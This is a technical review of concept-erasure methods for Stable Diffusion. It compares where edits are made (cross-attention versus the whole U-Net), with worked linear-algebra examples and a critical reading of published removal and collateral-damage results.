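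Suppose $\Delta W$ maps every token vector in a prompt to zero in every edited layer, and does the same for the empty prompt used for guidance. If the original and edited models start from the same noise, the same image features reach the first cross-attention layer in both. The keys and values are also the same, so the layer's output is too. This holds for every later layer and denoising step, so the two models produce identical pictures.

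Editing a convolution or a self-attention layer offers no such guarantee. The shift there is $\Delta W x$, where $x$ stands for image features, which every picture has regardless of its prompt. To leave a picture of a horse unchanged, $\Delta W$ would have to map the horse's features to zero at every position and noise level, and do the same for everything else the model should still draw. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of removal methods, expresses the usual view, calling cross-attention a "structurally modular entry point" for erasure.

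The guarantee covers only edits to keys and values, so it fits UCE and TIME better than ESD-x. ESD-x also changes the query and output matrices, which can alter the image of the horse even if its prompt has nothing in common with the target concept.

### Two observations behind the argument

Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the difference between self-attention and cross-attention with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". They mapped how much attention contributed at each place in the picture, using the first attention modules in the U-Net's third upsampling block. Self-attention contributed to the car in both pictures, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word. They therefore recommend ESD-x for removing a named artist and ESD-u for removing nudity, which should disappear even when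 the prompt doesn't mention it.

This example covers only one pair of pictures and one place in the network, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The second car appeared even though its prompt didn't contain the word "car", so an edit that works through that word may not affect it. Working through specific words keeps a cross-attention edit local, but it also means that implicit prompts can get around the edit.

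In the moongate experiment, the cross-attention weights showed the largest relative change. Kumari and colleagues got similar results with other training sets, and training only the key and value matrices worked about as well as training the whole U-Net.

But cross-attention has only 5% of the weights. If weights are of similar size throughout the network, cross-attention would need a relative change about 4.4 times that of the rest to account for even half of the total squared change. A large change in a weight also may not have a large effect on the picture.

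The same paper contains an early case of collateral damage from editing only the key and value matrices. When Kumari and colleagues trained those matrices only on moongate pictures, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced images that looked like moongates. Adding 200 real images with captions similar to the target prompt largely fixed this. So an edit confined to the text side can still damage a concept with a similar name.

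### A worked example with one neighbour

The likely cause is overlap between text vectors, and we can easily calculate its effect for the closed-form edit. In a small example, text vectors have two entries and the old matrix is the identity, so each vector's output before the edit is the vector itself. The target is $c = (1, 0)$, the anchor is $a = (0, 1)$, and a neighbour we want to keep is $n = (0.8, 0.6)$. The penalty $\lambda_2$ is 0.1 and the weight on preserved concepts $\lambda_1$ is 1.

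With a single target, the closed-form solution reduces to

$$\Delta W = (a - c)\,r^\top, \qquad r^\top = c^\top M^{-1}$$

Every vector $e$ therefore moves in the direction from the target to the anchor, by a fraction $r \cdot e$ of the distance between them.

Suppose first that the list of concepts to preserve contains only the anchor. Then

$$M = cc^\top + aa^\top + 0.1\,I = 1.1\,I, \qquad r = (0.91,\ 0)$$

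The target moves by 0.91 of the intended shift and the anchor doesn't move. But the neighbour moves by $0.91 \times 0.8 = 0.73$ of that shift, from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to $(0.07, 1.33)$. If the target is Van Gogh, the anchor is "painting" and the neighbour is Monet, Monet's name now produces almost none of what he shared with Van Gogh and an exaggerated amount of "painting".

Adding the neighbour to the list gives

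$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.74 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.46 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = (0.63,\ -0.21)$$

The neighbour now moves by only 0.38, but the target moves by only 0.63, so the removal is weaker. The anchor also moves, by 0.21 towards the target. In the painting example, the plain word "painting" would pick up a little of Van Gogh's style.

Other editing rules divide the damage differently among concepts. The table shows how far each concept moves as a fraction of the intended shift, and a minus sign means the concept moves towards the target.

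| Rule for the edit | Target | Neighbour | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1, preserve the anchor | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1, preserve the anchor and the neighbour | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.21 |
| Move the target all the way, disturb the other two as little as possible | 1 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| Move the target all the way, leave the neighbour exactly as it was | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Leave the neighbour and the anchor exactly as they were | 0 | 0 | 0 |

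The last row shows the basic limit. The neighbour and the anchor together span the whole plane, so a matrix that maps both to zero maps everything to zero, and no edit is possible.

Two dimensions leave unrealistically little room, and adding a third solves this particular problem. Let the target be $(1, 0, 0)$, the anchor $(0, 1, 0)$ and the neighbour $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, so that the neighbour has a direction of its own. Then $r = (1, 0, -1.33)$ moves the target all the way and leaves the other two in place. But the edit also affects concepts that nobody listed. A vector with a component in the third direction now moves by 1.33 times that component, whereas with $r = (1, 0, 0)$ that component would have no effect.

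The overlap also reflects visual features that concepts share. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) argue in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that a target's direction in the space of value vectors contains structure that other concepts need too. Cartoon characters share shapes and textures, painters share colours and brushstrokes, and all celebrities have faces. Erasing the full direction for one celebrity can therefore remove part of what the model uses to draw any face.

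Their method, CARE, leaves the weights alone and subtracts a direction from the value vectors while the model runs. For a target value $t$ and a matrix $B$ whose $N$ rows are the values of kept concepts, the direction is

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{N}B^\top B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

This shrinks the parts of $t$ that are shared with the kept concepts. The paper's main comparisons use $\gamma = 0.5$. With that value in the two-dimensional example, and the neighbour as the only kept concept, the cosine between the erased direction and the neighbour falls from 0.80 to 0.41. The cosine with the target also falls, from 1 to 0.87, so some of the target remains.

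### Running out of room

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build *SPEED* on the exact version of the locality argument. They prove that the usual least-squares edit always leaves some error on the preserved concepts. They instead restrict $\Delta W$ to the null space of the preserved vectors, so that it maps all of them to zero, and look within that space for the edit that best removes the target concept.

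The number of directions available for the edit is the length of a text vector minus the rank of the preserved list:

$$\dim(\text{null space}) = d_0 - \text{rank}(C_0 C_0^\top)$$

where $C_0$ holds the preserved vectors as columns. With the 768-entry text vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 500 preserved artists who contribute one independent vector each leave 268 directions, and 768 such vectors leave none. Before that point, an editor may have to treat some directions as empty when the preserved concepts do use them slightly. This makes room for the edit but brings back some of the damage.

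Li and colleagues respond by choosing the list more carefully. They first compute the edit that would remove the target without protecting other concepts, then measure how far it would shift each concept on the list and keep only those with an above-average shift. In the two-dimensional example, this keeps the neighbour and drops the anchor, which the edit wouldn't have moved anyway. The method therefore protects the concepts that need it, but only if they were on the original list.

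Some vectors appear in every prompt. In the CLIP text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The marker that opens a prompt has nothing before it, so its vector is always the same. An edit that shifts this marker's key or value therefore changes every image the model generates. Li and colleagues require the output for this marker to stay fixed, and Upman and colleagues skip its position.

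Names that begin with the same word cause a milder version of this problem. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, take Bill Clinton as a target and Bill Murray as someone to keep. The vector for "Bill" is identical in "a photo of Bill Clinton" and "a photo of Bill Murray" because the same words precede it, so any change to a key or value matrix has the same effect on it in both prompts. UCE partly avoids this by aligning only the last token of a name, where the two vectors differ.

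### How much an edit must disturb concepts nobody listed

Lee and colleagues also ask what happens to kept concepts in general, beyond any particular list. They treat the text vector of a kept concept as random. For one token, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, the expected squared shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W e\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2 + \|\Delta W \mu\|^2$$

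To see why, write $e = \mu + \sigma g$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. Then $\Delta W e = \Delta W\mu + \sigma\,\Delta W g$, and its squared norm expands into two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because $g$ has mean zero, and the average of $\|\Delta W g\|^2$ is $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$.

An editor can remove the $\mu$ term by choosing a $\Delta W$ that maps the mean to zero. The $\sigma^2$ term is harder to avoid. Since $\|\Delta W c\| \le \|\Delta W\|_F\,\|c\|$, shifting the target by a given amount requires a $\Delta W$ of at least a certain size, which sets a minimum for the expected disturbance elsewhere. Protecting listed concepts can raise this minimum. In the three-dimensional example, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is 2 for an edit constrained only to move the target, but 5.6 for one that must also leave the neighbour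 exactly in place.

The theorem itself covers a whole prompt of $m$ tokens and a mixture of $R$ Gaussians, with weights $\pi_r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W E\|_F^2 = C_3\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2 + \sum_{r=1}^{R} \pi_r\,\|\Delta W \mu_r\|_F^2$$

Here $E$ holds the token vectors as columns and $\mu_r$ holds their means under the $r$-th Gaussian. The theorem states $C_3 = \sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2$, but the constant should be $m \sum_r \pi_r \sigma_r^2$ because each of the $m$ tokens contributes its own variance term. The last line of the paper's proof includes the factor $m$. The correction increases the expected disturbance, which strengthens the paper's argument.

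Whether this minimum matters depends on how much kept concepts vary. Suppose the target vector has length 1, the edit responds only to that vector's direction, and the vectors for some kept concept scatter around their mean with a total variance of 1. If that variance is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, then $\sigma^2 = 1/768$, and the $\sigma^2$ term is about 0.13% of the target's squared shift for each token. A hundred such edits in unrelated directions would raise it to about 13%. For a single removal, the unavoidable part therefore looks small, and overlap with the target is likely to do more harm.

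The assumption of even scatter is also doubtful. If the vectors for painters vary mainly along a few directions, and the target painter's vector lies along them, an edit will shift other painters much more than the even-scatter formula predicts. Concepts that vary in other directions will shift less.

To get from the text vectors to the output of the layer, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. For image features $z$, the change in the output $\tau$ satisfies

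$$\|\tau_{\text{new}}(z, E) - \tau_{\text{old}}(z, E)\|_2 \;\le\; \sum_{h}\Big[\,C_1^h\,\|\Delta W_K^h E\|_F + C_2^h\,\|\Delta W_V^h E\|_F\Big]$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. When they computed the constants for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the key constant $C_1$ was much larger than the value constant $C_2$, especially near the middle of the U-Net. This fits the finding of Orgad and colleagues that editing only the values affected unrelated prompts less.

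The printed formula for $C_1$ gives too small a value, for two reasons. It uses the largest entry of the image features where the proof needs their length. It also treats the softmax as less sensitive for longer prompts, which is wrong when two tokens share nearly all the attention. Both corrections raise $C_1$, so they don't reverse the comparison between keys and values.

The bound is an upper limit on how much a layer's output can change, so a large bound doesn't prove that the output changes much. Lee and colleagues also assume, without proof, that a change in the layer's output can change the picture. They give no corresponding bound for edits to convolutions, self-attention or the whole U-Net, so the theorem can't show whether a cross-attention edit does more or less damage than those would. Their own remedy, a gate that applies the change only when the prompt seems to contain the target,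 still works inside the cross-attention layers. They object to adding the same $\Delta W$ for every prompt, which leaves open whether cross-attention is the best place to edit.

### Looking for the concept inside the U-Net

Everything so far concerns what an edit disturbs. How much of the target it removes is another matter, and that depends partly on where the model keeps its knowledge of what things look like. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, investigated this with causal tracing, a method that other researchers had developed for language models. It compares three runs of the model on the same caption:

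1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embedding of the important words, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer fits the caption.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy the activations of one layer from the clean run at every denoising step.

Basu and colleagues tested the layers of the U-Net one at a time, using 168 captions about objects, 560 about style, 560 about colour and 56 about actions. They counted a layer as causal for an attribute if the restored picture fit the caption again. They measured fit with the CLIP score and based the threshold on human ratings of ten prompts per attribute.

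Many layers could restore the picture, and they were most concentrated in the upsampling half of the network. Which layers worked depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A convolutional block in the downsampling half restored objects, and a feed-forward layer restored colour. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored actions, so the paper's introduction is too strong when it describes the cross-attention layers as not causally important. The results do support the weaker claim that much of the relevant information is outside cross-attention.

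A harsher version of the test replaced the entire text embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored layer. Restoring one early convolutional block still brought back the right object in the examples shown. By that point, the image features contained enough information about the object for the rest of the network to draw it without the prompt.

The method copies activations, which carry information from earlier computation, so these results don't show which weights store which concepts. The result for style involves the first self-attention layer, which runs before any cross-attention layer. At the first denoising step, with the same starting noise, its activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs because the prompt hasn't yet affected anything. Copying them can only help at later steps, when they reflect the style already forming in the clean run's image.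 The experiment therefore shows that this layer can pass on information about style, but not that its weights store it.

The pattern also varies between models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, causal layers were again common throughout the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion XL they were still scattered, but made up only about 5% of the layers. In DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of text encoder, no layer of the U-Net had a strong effect, so it is unknown where the model stores the knowledge. Several layers may hold it together, so that restoring any one of them is not enough.

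The 2024 study then used a method called LocoGen to find which cross-attention layers control an attribute. LocoGen gives most of these layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives a few neighbouring layers a version without the artist. It tries each group of neighbouring layers in turn and picks the one where the swap removes the most style, again measured by CLIP score.

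In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt in just two adjacent cross-attention layers removed an artist's style, and a different pair controlled objects. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style and five controlled objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from before and after such prompt swaps and confirmed the change in 92.58% of cases. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt and differed between "the British Monarch" and "the President of the United States".

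Basu and colleagues also made closed-form edits to the key and value matrices in the controlling layers. These edits removed styles and objects from the Stable Diffusion models but were less effective in DeepFloyd. In DeepFloyd's text encoder, each token's vector can depend on the tokens before and after it, so tokens after a name also contain information about it. Redirecting only the name's last token leaves that information in place, so an editor has to find the right tokens as well as the right layers to control a concept.

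### Controlling access to a concept and storing it

A layer can control whether a concept appears in an image even if the weights that draw it are somewhere else. The two studies by Basu and colleagues are therefore compatible, although one found information about a style in many parts of the U-Net and the other removed the style by changing the input to two layers. The second study's method, LocoGen, changes no weights, so the U-Net can still generate a Van Gogh as well as before. The picture lacks his style because the layers that would have triggered it received a different prompt.

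A closed-form edit to the key and value matrices works in much the same way. With the same lists and settings in every layer, it is equivalent to applying a fixed linear transformation to the text vectors. If that transformation has an inverse, as it nearly always does, some text vector makes the edited model reproduce the old behaviour exactly. In the two-dimensional example with only the anchor preserved, that vector is $(11, -10)$, which the edited matrix maps to $(1, 0)$, the target's original output. With the neighbour preserved as well, it is $(4.95, -3.95)$.

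These vectors are far from the ones that represent the example's concepts, and perhaps no prompt produces them. But a person who can run the U-Net directly can supply any vector without a prompt. Ordinary prompts can also produce a concept in ways that the edit didn't cover.

Basu and colleagues saw this happen in 2023 with their method, Diff-QuickFix, which makes a closed-form edit to one matrix in the text encoder. They replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. After they removed Van Gogh, the edit held for most paraphrases of his name, though notably not for "Starry Night painting". They also warn that an optimised prompt might recover a removed concept because the concept is still in the U-Net. A key and value edit, like their text-encoder edit, leaves the convolutions and self-attention layers unchanged.

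Letting training change the whole U-Net does not guarantee that it will remove a concept. If the loss measures the noise prediction only for prompts that name the target, training can satisfy it by cutting off access to the concept, even when every weight is free to change. The moongate experiment, which added a concept, hints that gradient descent may favour this solution. ESD-u prevents it by freezing cross-attention, so training has to change the layers that process image features, which the model also uses for every other image.

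## What happens when the same method is applied to different weights

Four papers from 2023 and 2024 each trained different sets of weights using the same removal method and loss. Three introduced ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation, respectively, and the fourth retested ESD. All four used early versions of Stable Diffusion, and none was mainly about comparing which weights to train.

### Artists' styles

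Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style once with ESD-x, which trains the cross-attention layers, and once with ESD-u, which trains the other layers. They then looked at pictures in his style and in the styles of three other artists. ESD-u also removed features of Van Gogh's style from the pictures in the other styles. ESD-x changed those pictures far less, and the paper calls its interference "negligible". This fits the argument about inputs, but the evidence is a few example pictures.

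The same paper also tests styles in a larger user study, but ESD-x is the only ESD variant included. The researchers removed the styles of four modern artists and one manga series, "Ajin: Demi-Human", one at a time. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist alongside another image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The study also included Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers the sampler away from a concept during generation, and negative prompts, which do something similar with the artist's name. Neither method changes the weights.

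| Image shown | Average rating when the edit removed this artist | Average rating when the edit removed another artist |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| SLD | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |

For comparison, the unedited model's imitations got 3.21, the artists' real works got 3.85, and real works by similar artists got 3.16.

ESD-x lowered the average rating by 2.09 points for the removed artist and by 0.29 for other artists. The second drop is uncertain because it is the difference between two averages with error margins of 0.15 and 0.18. Those margins may also be too narrow, since each average combines many ratings from the same 13 people.

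The test probably also misses slight damage. Participants rated a similar artist's real work almost as highly as the model's imitations, so they accepted quite large differences in style. If an edit made the model's imitations of one artist look a little more like a similar artist's work, the ratings might hardly change.

The rating of 1.12 is surprisingly low. If ESD-x had removed only what distinguishes an artist from their closest colleagues, its images should still have looked like those colleagues' work and scored around 3. Instead, participants were nearly certain that the artist hadn't made them. The rating may be this low because ESD trains the model to move away from the concept, past the prediction it would make with no prompt.

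LPIPS, which measures how much an image changes, suggests more disturbance than "negligible" implies. Gandikota and colleagues report it for ten style removals, five of them of famous painters such as Rembrandt and Picasso. The average distance from the original model's image was 0.38 for the removed style and 0.21 for unrelated styles, so pictures the edit should have left alone changed a little over half as much as its targets. Some of that change may be harmless. The paper has no LPIPS figures for ESD-u, so the Van Gogh pictures are the only direct comparison of the two variants on styles.

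### Nudity

Gandikota and colleagues give figures for both variants on only one target, nudity. They trained ESD-x and ESD-u on the word "nudity" at the same strength, $\eta = 3$, and generated images from the I2P prompts. The table shows the share of images in each I2P category that a pair of detectors flagged as inappropriate.

| Category | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
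| Violence | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Shocking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Self-harm | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hate | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harassment | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Illegal activity | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

ESD-x reduced the number of flagged images in the sexual category by about a third, and ESD-u reduced it by about two-thirds. One would expect a gap because many I2P prompts are implicit.

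ESD-u also had a larger effect on the other six categories, where its flagged share fell by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.05 for ESD-x. This may suit someone who wants a safer model, but it also means that the edit outside cross-attention was less specific to its target.

The size of this spillover is uncertain because an image counts as inappropriate if either NudeNet or Q16, a general classifier for offensive images, flags it. A violent scene with a naked person in it therefore counts under "violence", and if the edit removes the nudity, part of the fall in that category is the intended effect rather than spillover.

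A second group found a similar gap in removal a year later. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) applied both ESD variants to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated images from all 4,703 I2P prompts. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, NudeNet detected an exposed body part in 16.69% of images from the original model, 10.25% after ESD-x and 5.32% after ESD-u.

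Their results at higher thresholds show how much the apparent success of an edit depends on the detector:

| Confidence threshold | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | Share removed by ESD-x | Share removed by ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.69% | 10.25% | 5.32% | 39% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 10.91% | 5.83% | 2.36% | 47% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 5.46% | 2.17% | 0.74% | 60% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 2.02% | 0.68% | 0.23% | 66% | 89% |

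At every threshold, ESD-x left about two to three times as many flagged images as ESD-u did, though its own results look much better when only the most obvious nudity counts.

The absolute figures also differ between the two papers. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts before ESD-u and 134 afterwards, a fall of 83%. Bui and colleagues give rates at a threshold of 0.3 that work out to about 785 images before and 250 after, a fall of 68%. The two groups may have used different detector thresholds or counted different body parts.

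Neither paper shows whether ESD-x makes up for its weaker removal of nudity by doing less damage elsewhere. Bui and colleagues measured image quality after removing nudity and reported an FID of 17.14 for ESD, apparently the ESD-u version, since the removal rates in the same row match ESD-u's exactly. They give no such figure for ESD-x. They also write that their own method removes nudity better when it trains the weights outside cross-attention, but the table they cite includes only that version. So there is good evidence that a cross-attention edit removes less nudity from images made with these prompts, but almost none on how much less it damages everything else.

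### Objects, and the cost of a stronger edit

The best figures on damage come from experiments that removed whole classes of objects, but these tested only ESD-u. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class removed, and used an image classifier to check whether the models could still draw all ten classes. Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the removed class and to 63.2% on the nine other classes, although these objects have little in common with one another.

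The damage to other classes varied a lot with the class removed. Removing French horns worked almost perfectly, reducing accuracy on that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 75.8% to 49.4%. Removing garbage trucks lowered accuracy on the other classes by about as much. Removing churches lowered it least, from 78.7% to 71.6%, but the model still drew a recognisable church 54.2% of the time. In some of those pictures, the edit removed the crosses but left the building.

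Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for objects because its effect is broader, and the paper doesn't report the same ten removals under ESD-x for comparison. The 15-point average loss therefore measures the effect of one edit outside cross-attention, and it isn't evidence that a cross-attention edit would have caused a smaller loss.

The paper has a small test of ESD-x on one object, the Eiffel Tower. The researchers trained five models, each on a different paraphrase such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted them for the tower by name. The original model generated it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models generated it in 38 on average. A cross-attention edit can therefore affect a concept under a name it wasn't trained on, at least when the text encoder represents the two names similarly. But the test counted only Eiffel Towers, so it doesn't measure damage to other landmarks.

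Gandikota and colleagues also measured how the damage from ESD-u grows with the strength of the edit. They removed nudity at three values of $\eta$ and tested the models on the same ten object classes, with 1,000 images per class.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing the last few percentage points of nudity greatly reduces accuracy. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 removes another 5 points of nudity but lowers accuracy by 7 points. Raising it from 3 to 10 removes only 4 more points and lowers accuracy by another 20. FID improved slightly from 14.50 in the original model to 13.68 at $\eta = 1$, even though the model had become worse at drawing objects, then worsened to 17.27 at $\eta = 3$. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the improvement occurred because the real photographs used for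 comparison contain no nudity.

There is no equivalent table for ESD-x, so we don't know whether a cross-attention edit could remove more nudity at a higher $\eta$, or whether its damage to objects would rise just as steeply.

### Training the whole U-Net

Neither ESD variant trains the whole U-Net, but the tests of Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation each include a version that does.

Zhang and colleagues ran Forget-Me-Not, which reduces an image's attention to the target's name, on the whole U-Net and then on the cross-attention layers alone. Both versions could remove a concept, but when they trained the whole U-Net, the model lost its general ability to draw after fewer steps, sometimes before the removal was complete. Their example is a model that was meant to forget broccoli. They checked for this collapse by prompting each edited model for a picture of Elon Musk, and the evidence is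 again example pictures without measurements.

The two versions used the same settings apart from the number of steps. If those settings include the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, the comparison puts the whole U-Net at a disadvantage. The U-Net has about 20 times as many weights as its cross-attention layers, so a rate that suits those layers can change the model much more per step when it is applied to every weight. The collapse may therefore have happened mainly because the learning rate was too high for the whole U-Net.

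Kumari and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each set of weights when they tested Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat the target as a broader anchor concept. They used $2 \times 10^{-6}$, scaled by the batch size, for the key and value matrices, and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, without scaling, for the whole U-Net. Their third version trained only the text embedding inside the text encoder.

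They tested these versions on four characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and four artists (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and the digital painter Greg Rutkowski). For each removal, they generated 200 images each of the target, the anchor and related concepts that the edit should preserve, such as other breeds of cat. They used CLIP to score how well the images matched the concept's name, and repeated the measurement with small spelling mistakes in the target's name.

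With the learning rates tuned separately, the choice of weights made little difference. Kumari and colleagues describe the results for characters as comparable. The whole U-Net didn't collapse early, and for their example pictures they trained it for 200 steps, compared with 100 for the key and value matrices. This is the reverse of what happened with Forget-Me-Not, which suggests that the speed of collapse depends heavily on the learning rate.

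According to the caption of their main figure, training cross-attention "performs slightly worse for surrounding concepts" but copes better with misspellings. The accompanying text makes clear that the misspelling comparison is with the text-embedding version, not the whole U-Net. The embedding version did at least as well as the cross-attention version on correctly spelled names, but a small typo often brought the character back. One likely reason is that a misspelled name splits into different tokens, whose embeddings the edit never changed. The cross-attention version instead edits the key and value matrices, which receive the text encoder's output, where a misspelled "Grumpy Cat" may still resemble the original.

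The sentence about surrounding concepts probably also refers to the embedding version, so it isn't evidence that cross-attention edits do more damage than whole-U-Net edits. It doesn't support the usual view either, since Kumari and colleagues report no clear advantage for cross-attention over the whole U-Net in preserving related concepts.

In this study, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of weights to train. The researchers' main loss did best both when they trained the key and value matrices and when they trained the whole U-Net.

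Kumari and colleagues found that training the whole U-Net did work best for one task, stopping the model from reproducing eight memorised training images. Before the edits, 60.1% of the images generated from the original captions were close copies, and afterwards 0.3% were. They don't give the rates for the other two versions, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They also trained the whole U-Net much longer for this task, for 800 steps in seven of the eight cases.

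### Equal settings don't produce equal edits

Most of these comparisons hold the settings fixed and change only which weights are edited, but the same settings can produce edits of very different strength. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-x and ESD-u for the same 1,000 steps at the same learning rate. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts for the size of each weight's gradient, so at the start of training every weight moves by roughly the learning rate. ESD-u trains nearly 19 times as many weights, so the overall distance its weights move in the first step is about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as large, though this ratio may change in later steps.

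If one edit removes more of the target than another but also does more damage, it may have changed weights less suited to the purpose, or it may simply be a stronger edit. The effect of strength can be large. In the $\eta$ experiment, the loss of accuracy on objects grew almost fivefold even though the same set of weights was trained.

We can use the nudity figures from the ESD paper to estimate roughly how much each edit affects other content per unit of nudity removed. We divide the average fall in the six other I2P categories by the fall in the sexual category.

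| Edit | Fall in sexual content | Average fall in the other six categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x, $\eta = 3$ | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.42 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 1$ | 0.19 | 0.105 | 0.55 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 3$ | 0.23 | 0.162 | 0.70 |
| ESD-u, $\eta = 10$ | 0.27 | 0.213 | 0.79 |

ESD-x has the lowest, and therefore best, ratio, but it also removed the least nudity, and the ratio for ESD-u falls steadily as the edit gets weaker. If that trend continued, an ESD-u edit weak enough to remove only 0.12 could have a ratio of 0.42 or lower. Nobody reports training one, so these figures don't show whether editing cross-attention is better, worse or no different at equal removal.

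A fair test would train each set of weights at several strengths and measure both removal and damage for every resulting model. It would then compare models that remove the same amount. None of the four papers reports this comparison:

- Gandikota and colleagues match $\eta$, but their two edits remove different amounts of nudity. They measure the effect of varying $\eta$ only for ESD-u.
- Bui and colleagues find different amounts of removal and measure damage for only one of the two variants.
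- Zhang and colleagues vary the number of steps, which comes closer, but they judge both removal and damage by eye.
- Kumari and colleagues come closest. They plot removal and damage throughout training for each set of weights, so a reader could look for the point on each curve where removal is the same. But they don't report the comparison in that form or print the values behind the curves.

Whether two edits remove a concept equally also depends on the test prompts. In the user study, where prompts named the artists, ESD-x removed the artists' styles about as thoroughly as the rating scale could measure. On the I2P prompts, it removed much less nudity than ESD-u. Two edits could therefore remove the same amount on prompts that name the target but very different amounts on implicit prompts. If no setting of a cross-attention edit can match ESD-u on implicit prompts, the two can't be compared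 at equal removal there, and a developer has to decide whether the extra removal is worth the extra damage.

Two edits that remove a concept equally well can still differ in how much they damage other concepts if a setting unrelated to the choice of weights is poorly chosen. Bui and colleagues' method repeatedly searches for the concept that the edit disturbs most and protects it. When they increased the number of search steps from two to eight, removal of the target objects barely changed (98.7% to 98.8%), but the share of images in which the classifier recognised the objects to be kept fell from 63.8% to 54.1%.

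### Comparisons between whole methods

Far more papers compare complete methods, each with its own loss, edited weights and settings. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of which weights are edited, but they can test whether restricting an edit to cross-attention is enough to protect other concepts.

Bui and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't. In one experiment, they removed five of ten object classes together and checked whether the model could still draw the other five. They repeated this with four different choices of classes. In another experiment, they removed individual artists and used LPIPS to measure how much pictures in other artists' styles changed.

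| Method | Removed objects no longer recognised | Kept objects still recognised | Change in kept artists' pictures (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% | – |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 0.49 |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 0.40 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% | 0.76 |
| Bui and colleagues | 98.6% | 55.2% | 0.47 |

UCE, which changes only key and value matrices, did the least damage to the artists it was meant to keep but by far the most to the objects it was meant to keep. Bui and colleagues' own method also trains only cross-attention when it removes objects, but it kept 55.2% of the other objects recognisable, compared with 23.4% for UCE. All the methods removed at least 95% of the target objects, so a large difference in removal can't explain this gap of more than 30 points between two cross-attention edits.

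The likely causes are what each method replaces the target with and which concepts it protects. Removing five classes at once is also harder than removing one at a time, as in the ESD paper.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Results for kept objects varied widely with the choice of classes, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points for ESD and 9.7 for Concept Ablation, so the three-point gap between those two methods is well within the noise. The LPIPS figure may also exaggerate how much Concept Ablation harms pictures in kept artists' styles. These pictures changed almost as much as those for removed artists, which scored 0.82, but they still fitted their prompts about as well as the other methods' pictures did, with a CLIP score of 29.85 compared with 29.63 for ESD and 30.89 for UCE.

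The same method gets very different scores in different papers. Bui and colleagues tested ESD on four of the artists from the ESD paper and found an LPIPS of 0.72 for removed styles and 0.49 for kept ones. Gandikota and colleagues had found averages of about 0.36 and 0.22 for the same four. Bui and colleagues used longer prompts written for each artist, which may explain the difference, but they also don't say which ESD variant they used for styles.

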